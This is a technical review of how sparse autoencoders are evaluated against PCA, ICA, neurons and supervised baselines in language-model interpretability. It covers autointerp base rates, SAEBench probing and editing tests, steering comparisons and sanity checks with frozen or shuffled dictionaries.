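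Paulo and colleagues suggest taking the inactive examples from components that point in a similar direction. They cite other work in which many descriptions failed to distinguish such neighbors. This would be a stricter test for SAEs, but it can't be applied to PCA, whose components are all perpendicular and so have no neighbors. Choosing inactive examples by their text would work for every method, for example by using passages that contain the same token as an active example but do not activate the component.

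### What a score of 0.90 means

Most of these tests use about as many active examples as inactive ones, but in ordinary text most SAE components are inactive almost everywhere. A description can therefore score well and still be very unreliable.

Suppose a description correctly predicts activity on 90% of the tokens where a component is active (its sensitivity) and inactivity on 90% of the others (its specificity). On a balanced test it scores 0.90. In a million tokens of ordinary text, if the component is active on one token in 1,000, the description finds 900 of the 1,000 active tokens but also raises 99,900 false alarms. Its precision, the share of its positive predictions that are correct, is 900/100,800, or about 0.9%. If the component is instead active on half of all tokens, the description finds 450,000 active tokens and raises 50,000 false alarms, so its precision is 90%.

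In general, if the component is active on a share p of tokens, and the description has sensitivity s and specificity t,

precision = sp / (sp + (1 − t)(1 − p)).

The next table also gives the correlation between predicted and actual activity, treating both as simply on or off.

| Component active on | Balanced score | Precision | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 token in 1,000 | 0.90 | 0.9% | 0.08 |
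| 1 token in 64 | 0.90 | 12.5% | 0.31 |
| 1 token in 2 | 0.90 | 90% | 0.80 |

A balanced test therefore favors sparse methods, because a description of a rare component scores the same as an equally sensitive and specific description of a dense one. Correlation on ordinary text favors dense methods. Plain accuracy on ordinary text is a worse measure than either, since predicting that the component is never active would score 99.9% in the first row and 50% in the last.

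Descriptions of rare components may have a specificity well above 90%, since few tokens could be mistaken for a name like "Pulitzer," but a test with 100 inactive examples can't confirm this. If a component is active on one token in 1,000, a precision of 90% requires a specificity of 99.99%. A description with no false alarms in 100 examples could still have a false alarm rate of 3%, which would make its precision about 3%. Using many more inactive examples and publishing sensitivity and specificity separately, along with the component's real frequency, would solve most of the problem.

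*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) calls the SAEBench autointerp score "average precision," but the formula it gives is the share of correct predictions. Average precision normally summarises precision at different thresholds, and it depends on how rare the active examples are.

### The comparison with PCA and ICA in 2023

Cunningham and colleagues scored 150 components for each method on the residual stream of Pythia-70M. Their SAEs had 1,024 components, twice the activation's length.

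In the early layers, the SAE components scored far higher than the individual positions of the residual stream, random directions, PCA and ICA. This lead shrank with depth. ICA did about as well by layer 4, and the SAE was barely ahead in layer 5, the last. ICA was the best of the alternatives, and individual positions did no better than random directions. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that SAEs may work less well in later layers. They also suggest that later components may be more complex, or easier to explain by their effect on the output than by the text that activates them, in which case the score understates how interpretable they are.

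They also ran several checks:

- Using only random fragments in the test lowered all the scores considerably. The SAE still came out ahead, especially in the early layers.
- Letting PCA and ICA keep only K weights per token, with K equal to the average L0 of an SAE, removed only a small part of the SAE's lead.
- SAEs with fewer components than dimensions scored about as well as wide ones, so extra width does not explain the lead.

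The first check is stronger evidence for the SAE than it looks, because the SAE led even though sparse activity can lower its correlation scores. Each random fragment had to contain some variation in the component's weight, so an SAE component might be active on just one of a fragment's 64 tokens. In that case, the table above gives a description with 90% sensitivity and specificity a correlation of only 0.31, compared with 0.80 for a component that is active on half the tokens.

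The result for ICA is less certain. ICA converged slowly, so it was run on only about 4 million activations, while PCA had as much data as the SAEs. *ICA Lens* argues that this and other early comparisons used standard software that works badly on language models. With a million activations from GPT-2, the usual method met a strict convergence test in only 2 of 12 layers. It converged in 10 layers when every activation was scaled to the same length and the test was loosened to accept a fit once most of its components had settled. ICA's 2023 ranking may therefore partly reflect a poor fit.

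### Neurons made sparse

Paulo and colleagues compared SAEs with neurons, which they made sparse by counting only the 32 or 256 most active ones on each token. The 32-neuron setting is a reasonable match for the SAEs' L0, since the Gemma-2-9B SAEs with 131,000 components have an L0 of 30 to 66, depending on the layer. The table gives median scores.

| Components | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
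| Gemma-2-9B, SAE with 131,000 components | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| Gemma-2-9B, SAE with 16,000 components | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Gemma-2-9B, top 32 neurons | 0.62 | 0.59 |
| Gemma-2-9B, top 256 neurons | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, SAE with 262,000 components | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, top 32 neurons | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, top 256 neurons | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Descriptions assigned at random | 0.51 | 0.51 |

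Reducing the number of neurons from 256 to 32 narrows the 0.17 gap in fuzzing score between Gemma's neurons and its widest SAE by only 0.03, so a mismatch in L0 does not explain most of the SAE's lead. In Llama, the neurons score barely higher than random descriptions at either setting.

The match is still incomplete, because limiting the number of active neurons per token doesn't determine which ones are active. Neurons with generally large outputs will be in the top 32 on many tokens, and others almost never will. The SAEs also have far more components, although even the narrower Gemma SAE scores well above the neurons. Paulo and colleagues did not include PCA or ICA in this comparison.

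### Semi-NMF and other recent comparisons

More recently, *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups* (Shafran, Geiger and Geva, 2025) tested semi-NMF, the variant of NMF that can handle negative activations. It applied semi-NMF with 100 to 400 components to the neurons in the feed-forward blocks of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2.

Their score uses a language model to write five sentences that fit the component's description and five neutral ones, whereas the usual score has a model predict activity on existing text. For each sentence, they take the highest cosine similarity between the component's direction and any token's activation. The score is the logarithm of the ratio of the fitting sentences' average to the neutral sentences' average, so a positive score means that the component responds more to sentences about its own concept than to neutral ones.

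Over 75% of the semi-NMF components scored above zero. Overall they scored about as well as public SAEs or better, and higher than SAEs trained on the same data with the same number of components.

The score needs neither a threshold nor naturally active examples, so it is convenient for comparing sparse and dense methods. However, it can fail to detect an overly narrow description. If a component responds to all apostrophes but its description mentions only those in "don't," sentences that fit the description will activate it and neutral ones may not. The ratio also penalises a component that resembles every activation to some degree. Similarities of 0.10 and 0.05 give a score of 0.69, while 0.80 and 0.75 give only 0.06, although the difference is 0.05 in both cases. Because cosine similarity does not use the SAE's encoder, the score tests the SAE's directions but not its codes.

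The comparison with public SAEs is also uneven. Descriptions for the public SAEs came from Neuronpedia, while Shafran and colleagues generated the semi-NMF descriptions with their own prompt. The public SAEs also decompose the output of the feed-forward block instead of its neuron activations. The SAEs trained on the same data allow a fairer comparison, but SAEs are not designed for such small dictionaries. Shafran and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested semi-NMF with thousands of components. The November 2026 survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* still describes semi-NMF as competitive on small evaluations, with few systematic comparisons at large scale.

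Some newer scores include sparsity itself. *CE-Bench* (2025) measures how differently components respond to contrasting texts, then subtracts a penalty that depends on how many components are active. The size of the penalty was tuned to make the score agree as closely as possible with existing results. The penalty may be reasonable for ranking SAEs, but a dense PCA code would lose points however interpretable its components were. The tuning also makes the score's agreement with SAEBench weaker evidence.

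### Trained and untrained transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether a high score shows that an SAE has found something the language model learned. They trained TopK SAEs with 32 active components on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of these models with random weights. Some versions had every weight replaced by random numbers of a similar size, some kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the input), and some were taken from before the first training step. As a control, they fed a trained model a new random vector for every token, even when the same token recurred.

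They scored 100 components per SAE with fuzzing and reported the AUROC, the probability that the scoring model rates a random active example above a random inactive one. In Pythia-6.9B, the results for trained and random models overlapped, while the control was near chance. In Pythia-70M, though, the random models scored lower. Bricken and colleagues had likewise found a clear difference in a one-layer model.

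A random network can produce clear components because it still transforms the same word in roughly the same way each time. The SAEs for random models found components for single words such as "trainers," "papers" and "small," which are easy to describe. Heap and colleagues measured how narrowly each component responded by using the entropy of its activity over different tokens, which is low if the component responds to only one or two. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, as one would expect if the components became more abstract, but in random models it stayed low. Only the trained models had components that responded to many tokens and also scored well.

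The result shows that the average score mostly measures how predictable the components are from the text. It doesn't show that SAEs fail on trained models, as Heap and colleagues say themselves. In one test on Pythia-1B, an SAE with only four active components and a small dictionary reconstructed the activations much worse than the standard SAE but had a similar autointerp score. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), even frozen baselines score nearly as well as fully trained SAEs.

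The score therefore favors whichever decomposition of a trained model has more single-word components. This may help ICA as well as SAEs. *ICA Lens* finds that directions whose weights differ more from a normal distribution tend to need less surrounding text, which makes them easier to explain. It would help to report token entropy next to the score and to fit every method to a random copy of the model. If PCA's score dropped sharply on the random copy and the SAE's didn't, the SAE's higher score on the trained model would be weak evidence of what the model had learned.

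### Scoring without descriptions

A component may have a low score because it has no clear meaning or because its description is bad. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, avoid this problem by leaving out the description. In intruder detection, a person or a language model sees five passages, four that activate the component and one intruder that doesn't, and tries to pick the intruder. Random guessing is right 20% of the time. The four active passages all come from the same tenth of the component's range of strengths, and the intruder comes from passages that activate other components.

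People found the intruder 64% of the time for 105 SAE components in a small language model, and 78% of the time when the active passages were among those that activated the component most strongly. A third of the components scored over 80%, and one in seven scored under 30%. Scores from the language model Claude Sonnet 3.5 largely matched people's scores on which components were clear, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

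A second method, which takes less compute, uses a small model to turn passages into vectors, then checks whether passages that activate a component lie closer to each other than to passages that don't. The correlation between these scores and human intruder scores was 0.42 before Paulo and Belrose trained the small model for the task, and 0.78 afterward.

Both methods remove the requirement that a component's meaning fit in a sentence, which could help any decomposition whose components follow patterns that are easy to recognise but hard to put into words. Neither solves the base-rate problem, since both still use a fixed mix of active and inactive passages.

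It is still unclear whether the new methods would change the ranking of decompositions, because Paulo and Belrose tested only SAEs and transcoders, a related kind of sparse network. Within the SAEs, the language model's intruder scores correlated at 0.78 with fuzzing scores and 0.56 with detection scores, so a component that does well on fuzzing usually gets a good intruder score too. But two scores that correlate across the components of one method can still produce different rankings of the methods.

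PCA components would probably score poorly on intruder detection. Their "inactive" passages would be those with weights below some threshold, so the intruder would differ from the others only in degree. Paulo and Belrose tried a version of this with SAEs, in which all five passages activate the component but one activates it at a different strength. Even when the other four passages were of the strongest kind and the intruder was of the weakest, the language model Llama 3.1 70B found the intruder only 51% of the time. With the strengths reversed, it did worse than chance, at about 13%.

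## Scores from probing and causal interventions

Autointerp scoring begins with a component and involves finding its meaning. Probing and causal interventions can begin with a concept that has known labels, such as a person's profession. Probing measures how well a few components detect the concept, and a causal intervention measures what changes when someone edits those components. SAEBench includes both kinds of test. Four of its eight evaluations are especially useful for comparing SAEs with other methods: sparse probing, RAVEL, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation.

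### Sparse probing

Karvonen and colleagues use 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a biography describes a nurse or whether a file contains Python code. They average each component's weight over the tokens of a text, then pick the K components whose averages differ most between positive and negative examples. They train a logistic regression on those K averages, and the score is its accuracy on new texts. The main results use K = 1.

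Sparse probing measures how far a method concentrates information in a few components. When the positions of the residual stream serve as the components, the score is 0.65 in the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B, and every SAE does significantly better. This baseline can be low even when the activations contain the information. In Pythia-1B, a classifier that reads the whole residual stream reaches 94%.

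Probing can score dense methods without a threshold, because logistic regression accepts any value, positive or negative. It can also score K-means, since averaging the K-means code over a text gives the share of tokens in each cluster. A fair comparison needs the same K, labelled texts, averaging and classifier for every method.

The rule for picking components may still disadvantage PCA, because it ignores how much each component varies. Suppose the class means differ by 2 on one component, with a standard deviation of 10 within each class, and by 1 on another, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The rule picks the first component. If the weights are normally distributed and the classes are equal in size, the best threshold on that component is right only 54% of the time, while the best threshold on the second is right 84% of the time. The leading principal components have the largest spread,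 so this mistake is more likely with PCA than with an SAE. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation would avoid it. Karvonen and colleagues cite earlier evidence that the simple rule works about as well as more complex ones, but that evidence comes from neurons.

### Swapping components in RAVEL

In *RAVEL*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) test whether a method can change one fact about an entity without changing others. They run a language model on "Paris is in the continent of" but replace some component weights at "Paris" with those from a text about Tokyo. If the chosen components represent the continent, the model should answer "Asia." The same swap in "People in Paris speak" should leave the answer as "French." The cause score is the share of intended changes that succeed, the isolation score is the share of other answers that stay the same, and the final score is their average.

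Swapping nothing gives a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 1, while swapping the entire activation gives roughly the reverse. The two scores average about 0.5 in both cases, so an average of 0.5 is the natural zero point.

Choosing which components to swap requires labels. Huang and colleagues trained a sparse linear classifier for each attribute and kept the components with large enough coefficients, using the same procedure for PCA and SAEs. SAEBench instead trains a mask, with one on-off switch per component, on 7,000 examples and tests it on another 3,000. The labels and the selection method should be the same for every decomposition. Even then, an SAE with 65,000 components has far more candidates to choose from than PCA.

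Swapping PCA components is exact, but swapping SAE features adds the SAE's reconstruction error to the model's activation. Huang and colleagues warn that a large error makes the test less faithful to the model. Karvonen and colleagues found that adding back, after the swap, what the SAE failed to reconstruct often lowered the final score by about 0.02, so they leave this step out.

With equal supervision, SAEs have no clear advantage on this kind of test. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark that includes RAVEL, trains the same kind of mask on raw activation positions, principal components and public SAEs. Neither PCA nor the SAEs generally beat the raw positions, possibly because a trained mask can combine many positions to compensate for a poor set of directions. Reporting or capping the number of components each mask keeps would help test this.

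*From Directions to Regions* (2026) applies the same masking to a method that divides activations into regions and gives each region its own local directions. On multiple-choice questions, this method scored up to 15 points higher than SAEs and, in Gemma, also higher than PCA. Local directions are therefore another alternative to a single set of orthogonal directions, alongside overcomplete sparse dictionaries.

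### Deleting components

Spurious correlation removal starts with a deliberately biased classifier. Karvonen and colleagues train it only on male professors and female nurses, so it learns to use gender as well as profession. They then set the K components that contribute most to a gender classifier to zero, and test the biased classifier on a balanced set. The score is

(accuracy after deletion − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before).

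If deletion raises accuracy from 60% to 81%, and a classifier trained directly on profession reaches 95%, the score is 21/35 = 0.6.

Targeted probe perturbation extends this to several classes. For each class, such as dentist or architect, it deletes the K components that most support that class's classifier. The score is the average drop in the matching classifier's accuracy minus the average drop in the others'. If deleting the "dentist" components lowers the dentist classifier's accuracy by 20 points and the others' by 2 points each, the difference for that class is 18 points.

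Both tests add the SAE's reconstruction error back, so only the deletion changes the activation. This makes it easy to include PCA with a limited number of components, or any other method that reconstructs poorly. But deleting the same number of components, K, can change the activation by different amounts. With 64 of 16,384 SAE components active per token, deleting 20 typical ones changes only 0.08 weights per token on average, while deleting 20 principal components changes 20. The selected SAE components are more active than typical ones on the relevant texts, but the imbalance probably remains large.

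The size of what is removed matters because these classifiers are linear. If w is the classifier's direction, deleting component i changes its output by −zᵢ(w·dᵢ), so a larger weight zᵢ has a larger effect. It would help to measure the average squared length of what each method removes, and to plot the score against both this size and K. The replacement value also needs to mean the same thing for each method. In PCA, a weight of zero is the average, but for a raw neuron, zero may be far from any value it normally takes.

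### Rankings that differ from reconstruction

These scores rank SAE designs differently than reconstruction does. In the SAEs with 65,000 components for Gemma-2-2B, Matryoshka comes fifth of seven designs on reconstruction below an L0 of 100, ahead of only p-annealing and ReLU. Yet at moderate L0 it leads on five scores: absorption, RAVEL, sparse probing, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. Karvonen and colleagues put its margin on absorption and spurious correlation removal at 30 to 40%. Similarly, gated SAEs recover more of the loss than p-annealing SAEs but do worse on absorption.

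The Matryoshka advantage on spurious correlation removal also depends on the language model. It does not appear in Pythia-160M, perhaps because the smaller model represents concepts such as professions less clearly.

Reconstruction is also a poor guide to how SAEs compare with simpler methods. SAEs outperform PCA at sparse probing even though PCA reconstructs perfectly. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that baseline methods outperform SAEs on several of the benchmark's tasks.

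### Fifteen SAEs and one steering target

*A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (August 2026) gives the clearest example of matched intervention size. It studies AION-1, a model that estimates the properties of galaxies. One of the model's inputs is a map of which pixels survey software has assigned to an object. Shifting this map by 25 pixels without altering the image changes the model's brightness estimate by 79% for the median galaxy.

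The experiment tests whether steering, adding a fixed vector to the activations while the model runs, can repair this. Recovery is the share of the lost brightness estimate that steering restores, where 0% is the result with the shifted map and 100% is the result with the correct one. The simplest steering vector is the difference in means, the average activation with correct maps minus the average with shifted ones. The SAE vectors combine the components that are much more active with correct maps.

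Every vector is rescaled to the same length and multiplied by the same coefficient α. Otherwise, a method could score highest just because its vectors are longer, since doubling the length of a small vector roughly doubles its effect.

The study trained SAEs with three widths and three values of k, plus two more random seeds for each width at k = 32. It refitted PCA at each k. The table gives recovery on 192 held-out galaxies at α = 4.

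| Method | k = 16 | k = 32 | k = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE, 2,048 components | 38.7% | 62.8%, 63.9%, 45.5% | 63.0% |
| SAE, 8,192 components | 37.4% | 31.5%, 26.0%, 34.2% | 53.5% |
| SAE, 32,768 components | 74.7% | 54.2%, 69.7%, 52.2% | 36.4% |
| PCA | 68.1% | 72.4% | 73.4% |

All 15 SAEs beat a random vector of the same length, which recovered 13.4%. Two beat the difference in means, which recovered 64.3%. Only one beat PCA at the same k, and its lead of 6.6 points was smaller than the spread between seeds at every width. At k = 32, the SAEs recovered an average of 57%, 31% and 59% over the three seeds at the three widths, all less than PCA or the difference in means.

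The best SAE for steering, which recovered 74.7%, had the worst reconstruction of all 15 (FVU 0.067), and only 10.5% of its components were alive. The SAE with the lowest FVU (0.023) recovered 53.5%. Across all 15, the correlation between FVU and recovery is about 0.33, so worse reconstruction went with slightly better steering, but 15 SAEs are too few to establish a trend.

The study fixed α = 4 before running the test, because large interventions raise the brightness estimate whatever their direction. In an earlier experiment on the same model, doubling α from 4 to 8 raised the difference in means' recovery from 46% to 89%, but it also raised a random vector's recovery from 5% to 66%, so the lead over random shrank from 41 points to 23. In the SAE comparison, which uses a different scale for α, the random vector reached 48% at large sizes. Recovery only measures whether the estimate goes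 back up, so this nonspecific effect counts as success. Reporting each method at its best α would reward that effect. Fixing α in advance avoids this and also prevents anyone from picking the size that favors a preferred method.

This is strong evidence that a single SAE can mislead, but weak evidence about SAEs in general, because it covers only one layer of one model, one type of galaxy and one target. The target also suits the difference in means, since the correct and shifted maps provide ready-made pairs and the resulting changes point in similar directions for most galaxies. An SAE might do better on a concept that takes different forms in different contexts.

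The SAEs may also have done poorly because the study chose components by the gap in their activity between correct and shifted maps, without measuring each component's effect on the output. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) shows that such a shortcut can be unreliable. At the median, a coefficient used to select components was about 130 to 400 times as large as the measured steering effect, and it had the opposite sign for 21 to 50% of the pairs tested. A separate attribution score did predict the effect. An SAE might therefore steer better with another selection rule, but a fair comparison would also have to try other rules for the other methods.

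A comparison can also use the same steering procedure for every method. *Sparse Autoencoders as a Steering Basis for Phase Synchronization* (2026) steers a model of fluid flow by selecting pairs of oscillating components and rotating them, with the same parameters and objective for an SAE, PCA and the raw activations. The methods still differ in width, since the SAE has 1,024 components and the other two have 128 dimensions.

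### Supervised dictionaries as a reference

A low score can mean that a decomposition is poor or that the task is hard for any method. To distinguish these cases, *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025) builds a dictionary from labels and uses its score as an upper reference.

The task is to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to," where GPT-2 should answer "Mary." Three attributes describe each sentence: the name that should come next, the repeated name, and which of them appears first. Each value of an attribute, such as "the next name is Mary," has a supervised component, which is the average activation over sentences with that value minus the average over all sentences. The reconstruction of a sentence's activation is the overall average plus the components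 for its three attribute values. To change the answer from Mary to Mike, one subtracts the "Mary" component and adds the "Mike" component.

Makelov and colleagues limit the SAE to an equally small edit of two components, typically removing one and adding another, and set their TopK SAEs to three active components to match the supervised dictionary. An edit succeeds if the model predicts the same next token as it does with the activation from a sentence that contains the new name.

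Equal counts are not enough here either. An SAE could have a separate component for every combination of the three attributes, and replacing that one component would overwrite the whole activation. Makelov and colleagues therefore also measure how much of the reconstruction the removed components account for. If component i has weight zᵢ and direction dᵢ, its share is

zᵢdᵢ·(x̂ − b) / ‖x̂ − b‖²,

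and the shares of all active components add up to 1. A good edit changes the intended attribute while removing only a small share.

Standard SAEs did much worse than the supervised dictionary, but gated and especially TopK SAEs came close. These SAEs were trained on sentences from the task itself, and standard SAEs trained on ordinary web text instead did even worse. The method also requires knowing the right attributes, which Makelov and colleagues took from earlier work on how GPT-2 solves this task, and it is harder to apply to open-ended text.

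An unsupervised method can score higher than a supervised reference. In *From Directions to Regions*, the unsupervised method beats a leading supervised one at changing a city's continent. The reference still helps in judging the size of a gap. SAEBench's supervised reference for RAVEL scores 0.87, so a method that scored 0.70 would cover 54% of the distance from 0.5, the score for doing nothing. SAEBench trained this reference for ten passes over the data and the SAE masks for two, because the reference has more parameters to learn.

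### Baselines that know the concept

Several well-known negative results come from comparing SAEs with methods that learn each concept from labels. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests 500 concepts in two Gemma models. The supervised methods get 144 labelled examples per concept, while the ordinary SAE uses a component chosen by its written description. The table gives averages over four layers. Detection is measured by AUROC. For steering, a language model rates from 0 to 2 whether the output expresses the concept, follows the instruction and reads fluently.

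| Method | Labelled examples | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Yes | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, component chosen with labels | Yes | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| SAE, component chosen by description | No | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| PCA | Positive examples only | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Prompting | No | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The SAE does worse than the difference in means at detection mostly because the difference in means uses labels. Choosing the SAE's component with the same labelled examples closes 90% of the gap. This doesn't improve steering, so a component that detects a concept well is not necessarily a good way to produce it.

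Wu and colleagues refit PCA on each concept's positive examples and use only the first component, so the PCA row does not measure PCA as a decomposition. The proper counterpart to the SAE with labels would be a single PCA fitted to general text, with the labels used only to choose a component.

Wu and colleagues tune the size of the intervention separately for each method and concept on half of the test instructions, then score the result on the other half. The astronomy study uses a fixed size, but tuning is reasonable here because the rating, unlike recovery, penalises interventions that damage the text.

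Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this benchmark underestimated SAEs. They matched SAE components to topic tags on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, kept the best 50 matches and tuned the steering strength for each. On several sites, the SAEs then steered about as well as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning, had in Wu and colleagues' tests, though prompting still worked better. But LoRA was scored on the original concepts, while the SAEs were scored on concepts chosen because the SAEs represent them well. Prompting also improved on the new concepts, which suggests they are easier. The result shows that better selection helps SAEs, but a fair comparison would need LoRA trained on the same topics.

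Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, give every method labels and test whether SAEs improve the best available classifier. They use 113 datasets and five kinds of baseline, including logistic regression on the full activation and on its leading principal components. For each dataset, they pick the method that does best on validation data and report its test score. Adding SAE classifiers to the options slightly lowered the average test score when data were plentiful, and did not meaningfully improve it when data were scarce or classes were unbalanced.

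How often SAE classifiers won depended heavily on the strength of the baseline. When both the SAE classifiers and the baselines read only the last token of each text, the SAE classifiers won on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when only the SAE classifiers could use every token, and fell to 8.7% when the baselines could too.

These studies test whether an SAE is worth using when the concept is known and some labelled examples are available. A negative answer doesn't show that PCA or clustering is a better decomposition. An SAE's encoder computes its code from the activation, so the code cannot contain information that is unavailable to a classifier on the full activation. The SAE's possible advantage is that it provides candidate components before anyone has named a concept, which a supervised method cannot do. To compare SAEs with PCA for this purpose, one would fit both without labels,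 then use the same labelled examples to select the same number of components from each.

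## Random dictionaries, known features and repeated runs as checks on the scores

When an SAE scores higher than PCA, the result means little unless the score passes three checks. A dictionary of random directions should score lower, a dictionary closer to features known to be present should score higher, and repeating the experiment should give about the same score. Several widely used scores fail at least one of these.

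### SAEs with random parts

Heap and colleagues randomised the language model and trained ordinary SAEs on it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues instead keep the trained language model and randomise part of the SAE. They train three frozen baselines:

- In the frozen decoder, the components keep their random initial directions and only the encoder learns.
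- In the frozen encoder, the encoder's directions stay random, while its thresholds and the dictionary learn.
- In the soft-frozen decoder, the components can move, but each keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its initial direction. (Cosine similarity is the dot product of two directions of length 1.)

Each baseline has the same width, target L0, training data and settings as the fully trained SAE, so it matches the SAE more closely than PCA can. Comparing the two shows how much of a score comes from selecting among many directions rather than learning them.

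The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 components and an L0 of 160, in the middle layer of Gemma-2-2B. Each figure is the average of three runs. Probing uses a single component, and the causal editing score comes from RAVEL.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
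| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

The autointerp scores come from one run with 200 components per SAE. The soft-frozen decoder scored 0.88 and the fully trained SAE 0.90. Even with the frozen encoder, about 30% of components scored above 0.7.

### How closely the baselines match

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs on interpretability, probing and causal editing, but they pick the best baseline separately for each score. The frozen decoder comes closest on probing and the soft-frozen decoder on causal editing, and neither does well on both. On causal editing, changing nothing scores about 0.5, and the frozen decoder improves on that by only a quarter as much as the trained SAE does.

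They also ran significance tests for two SAE designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU (which learns a separate threshold for each component), at three sites in two language models. Counting two kinds of random directions for the fully frozen baselines, this makes 30 comparisons. The trained SAE explained significantly more variance in all 30, and did significantly better on probing in 21 and on causal editing in 20.

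Much of the apparent match comes from the soft-frozen decoder, which appears in six of these comparisons. It was never significantly worse than the trained SAE on causal editing, and was significantly worse only twice on probing. The fully frozen baselines were significantly worse in 19 of 24 comparisons on probing and 20 of 24 on causal editing. The four exceptions on causal editing all come from one layer of Gemma-2-2B, where the trained SAE scores only 0.51. The counts include at least one baseline that explained none of the variance and evidently failed to train.

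A difference that isn't significant doesn't show that two methods are equal, especially with three runs each. For the probing scores of 0.721 and 0.692 in the table, a 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −0.02 to 0.08. Single positions of the residual stream score 0.65 in SAEBench's tests on this model. If that figure applies here, the difference of 0.03 is about 40% of the trained SAE's lead over using no decomposition. To show that two methods match, one has to choose the largest difference that would not matter and show that the whole interval lies within that distance of zero.

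Matching on variance explained instead of L0 would change the comparison considerably. At an L0 of 160, the frozen decoder leaves almost three times as much variance unexplained as the trained SAE. To explain 0.85 of the variance, it would need an L0 of at least 240, assuming the added components explain no more on average than the first 160, so a reader would have many more components to interpret on each token. The extra components might help with causal editing, but the frozen decoder scored at most about 0.62 on that test at L0 values up to 320.

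Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not a rejection of SAEs. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and examining the gap on each score separately. This is good advice, because their own results include gaps that a single claim that the baselines match would leave out.

### What a cosine limit of 0.8 allows

Korznikov and colleagues argue that the soft-frozen decoder is extremely unlikely to contain real features, because with 73,728 random starting directions in 2,304 dimensions, the probability that any component could reach a given feature's exact direction is below 10⁻³¹⁵. If they are right, the decoder's good scores would show that a dictionary can score well without representing real features.

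But a component can partly represent a feature without pointing exactly along it. If w is its initial direction, the limit allows it to become

0.8w + 0.6u,

where u is any direction of length 1 perpendicular to w. In so many dimensions, w is nearly perpendicular to any given feature, so training can choose a u that lies almost along the feature. The component then has a cosine similarity of about 0.6 with the feature, while the best match among 73,728 random directions would be only about 0.10. Several components can also share the same u. The average of four such components has a cosine similarity of 0.83 with the feature, because their random parts partly cancel, though this uses four active components instead of one.

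Results with stricter limits suggest that the learned part matters. The next table shows these results alongside those for a fully frozen decoder with the same kind of random directions.

| Cosine limit | Largest learned part | Variance explained | Probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fully trained) | 1 | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
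| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (fully frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Even with a limit of 0.95, the SAE closes 62% of the gap in variance explained between the fully frozen and fully trained decoders. The causal editing score declines little as the limit tightens from 0.80 to 0.95, as Korznikov and colleagues emphasise, but it drops much more, from 0.681 to 0.562, when the decoder is fully frozen. The soft-frozen decoder is therefore better described as a dictionary with noisy learned directions than as a random one.

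Probing follows a different pattern, with the fully frozen decoder doing slightly better than all the soft-frozen ones. This makes sense because probing uses only the code, which comes from an encoder trained without such constraints.

### Scores that ignore the dictionary

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, an audit of SAEBench published in May 2026, David Chanin damaged a public 16,000-component SAE for Gemma-2-2B in two ways. In one version he shuffled the dictionary, so that each weight in the code multiplied the wrong component. In the other he used random weights and adjusted the threshold to keep L0 at about 125.

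| Score | Intact SAE | Shuffled dictionary | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five components | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| Autointerp | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| RAVEL | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |

Shuffling makes the reconstruction useless but leaves the probing and autointerp scores unchanged. Good results from a frozen decoder on these two scores are therefore unsurprising, and the frozen encoder is the more informative baseline for them.

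The SAE with random weights does worse on every score, although the result for targeted probe perturbation is uncertain because the intact SAE's score had a standard deviation of 0.029. This doesn't contradict Korznikov and colleagues, since their baselines always train part of the SAE. The scores can distinguish a trained SAE from an untrained one, but are less reliable at distinguishing it from a partly trained one. Random weights still reach 0.744 on probing, so an SAE that scores 0.80 is only about 0.06 better than one that has learned nothing.

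No paper seems to be devoted to answering Korznikov and colleagues, but others provide relevant evidence. Makelov and colleagues tested dictionaries by editing a few components to change the name GPT-2 predicts. Shi and colleagues point out that a frozen decoder did much worse than trained dictionaries in this test. At least one causal test therefore distinguishes learned directions from random ones.

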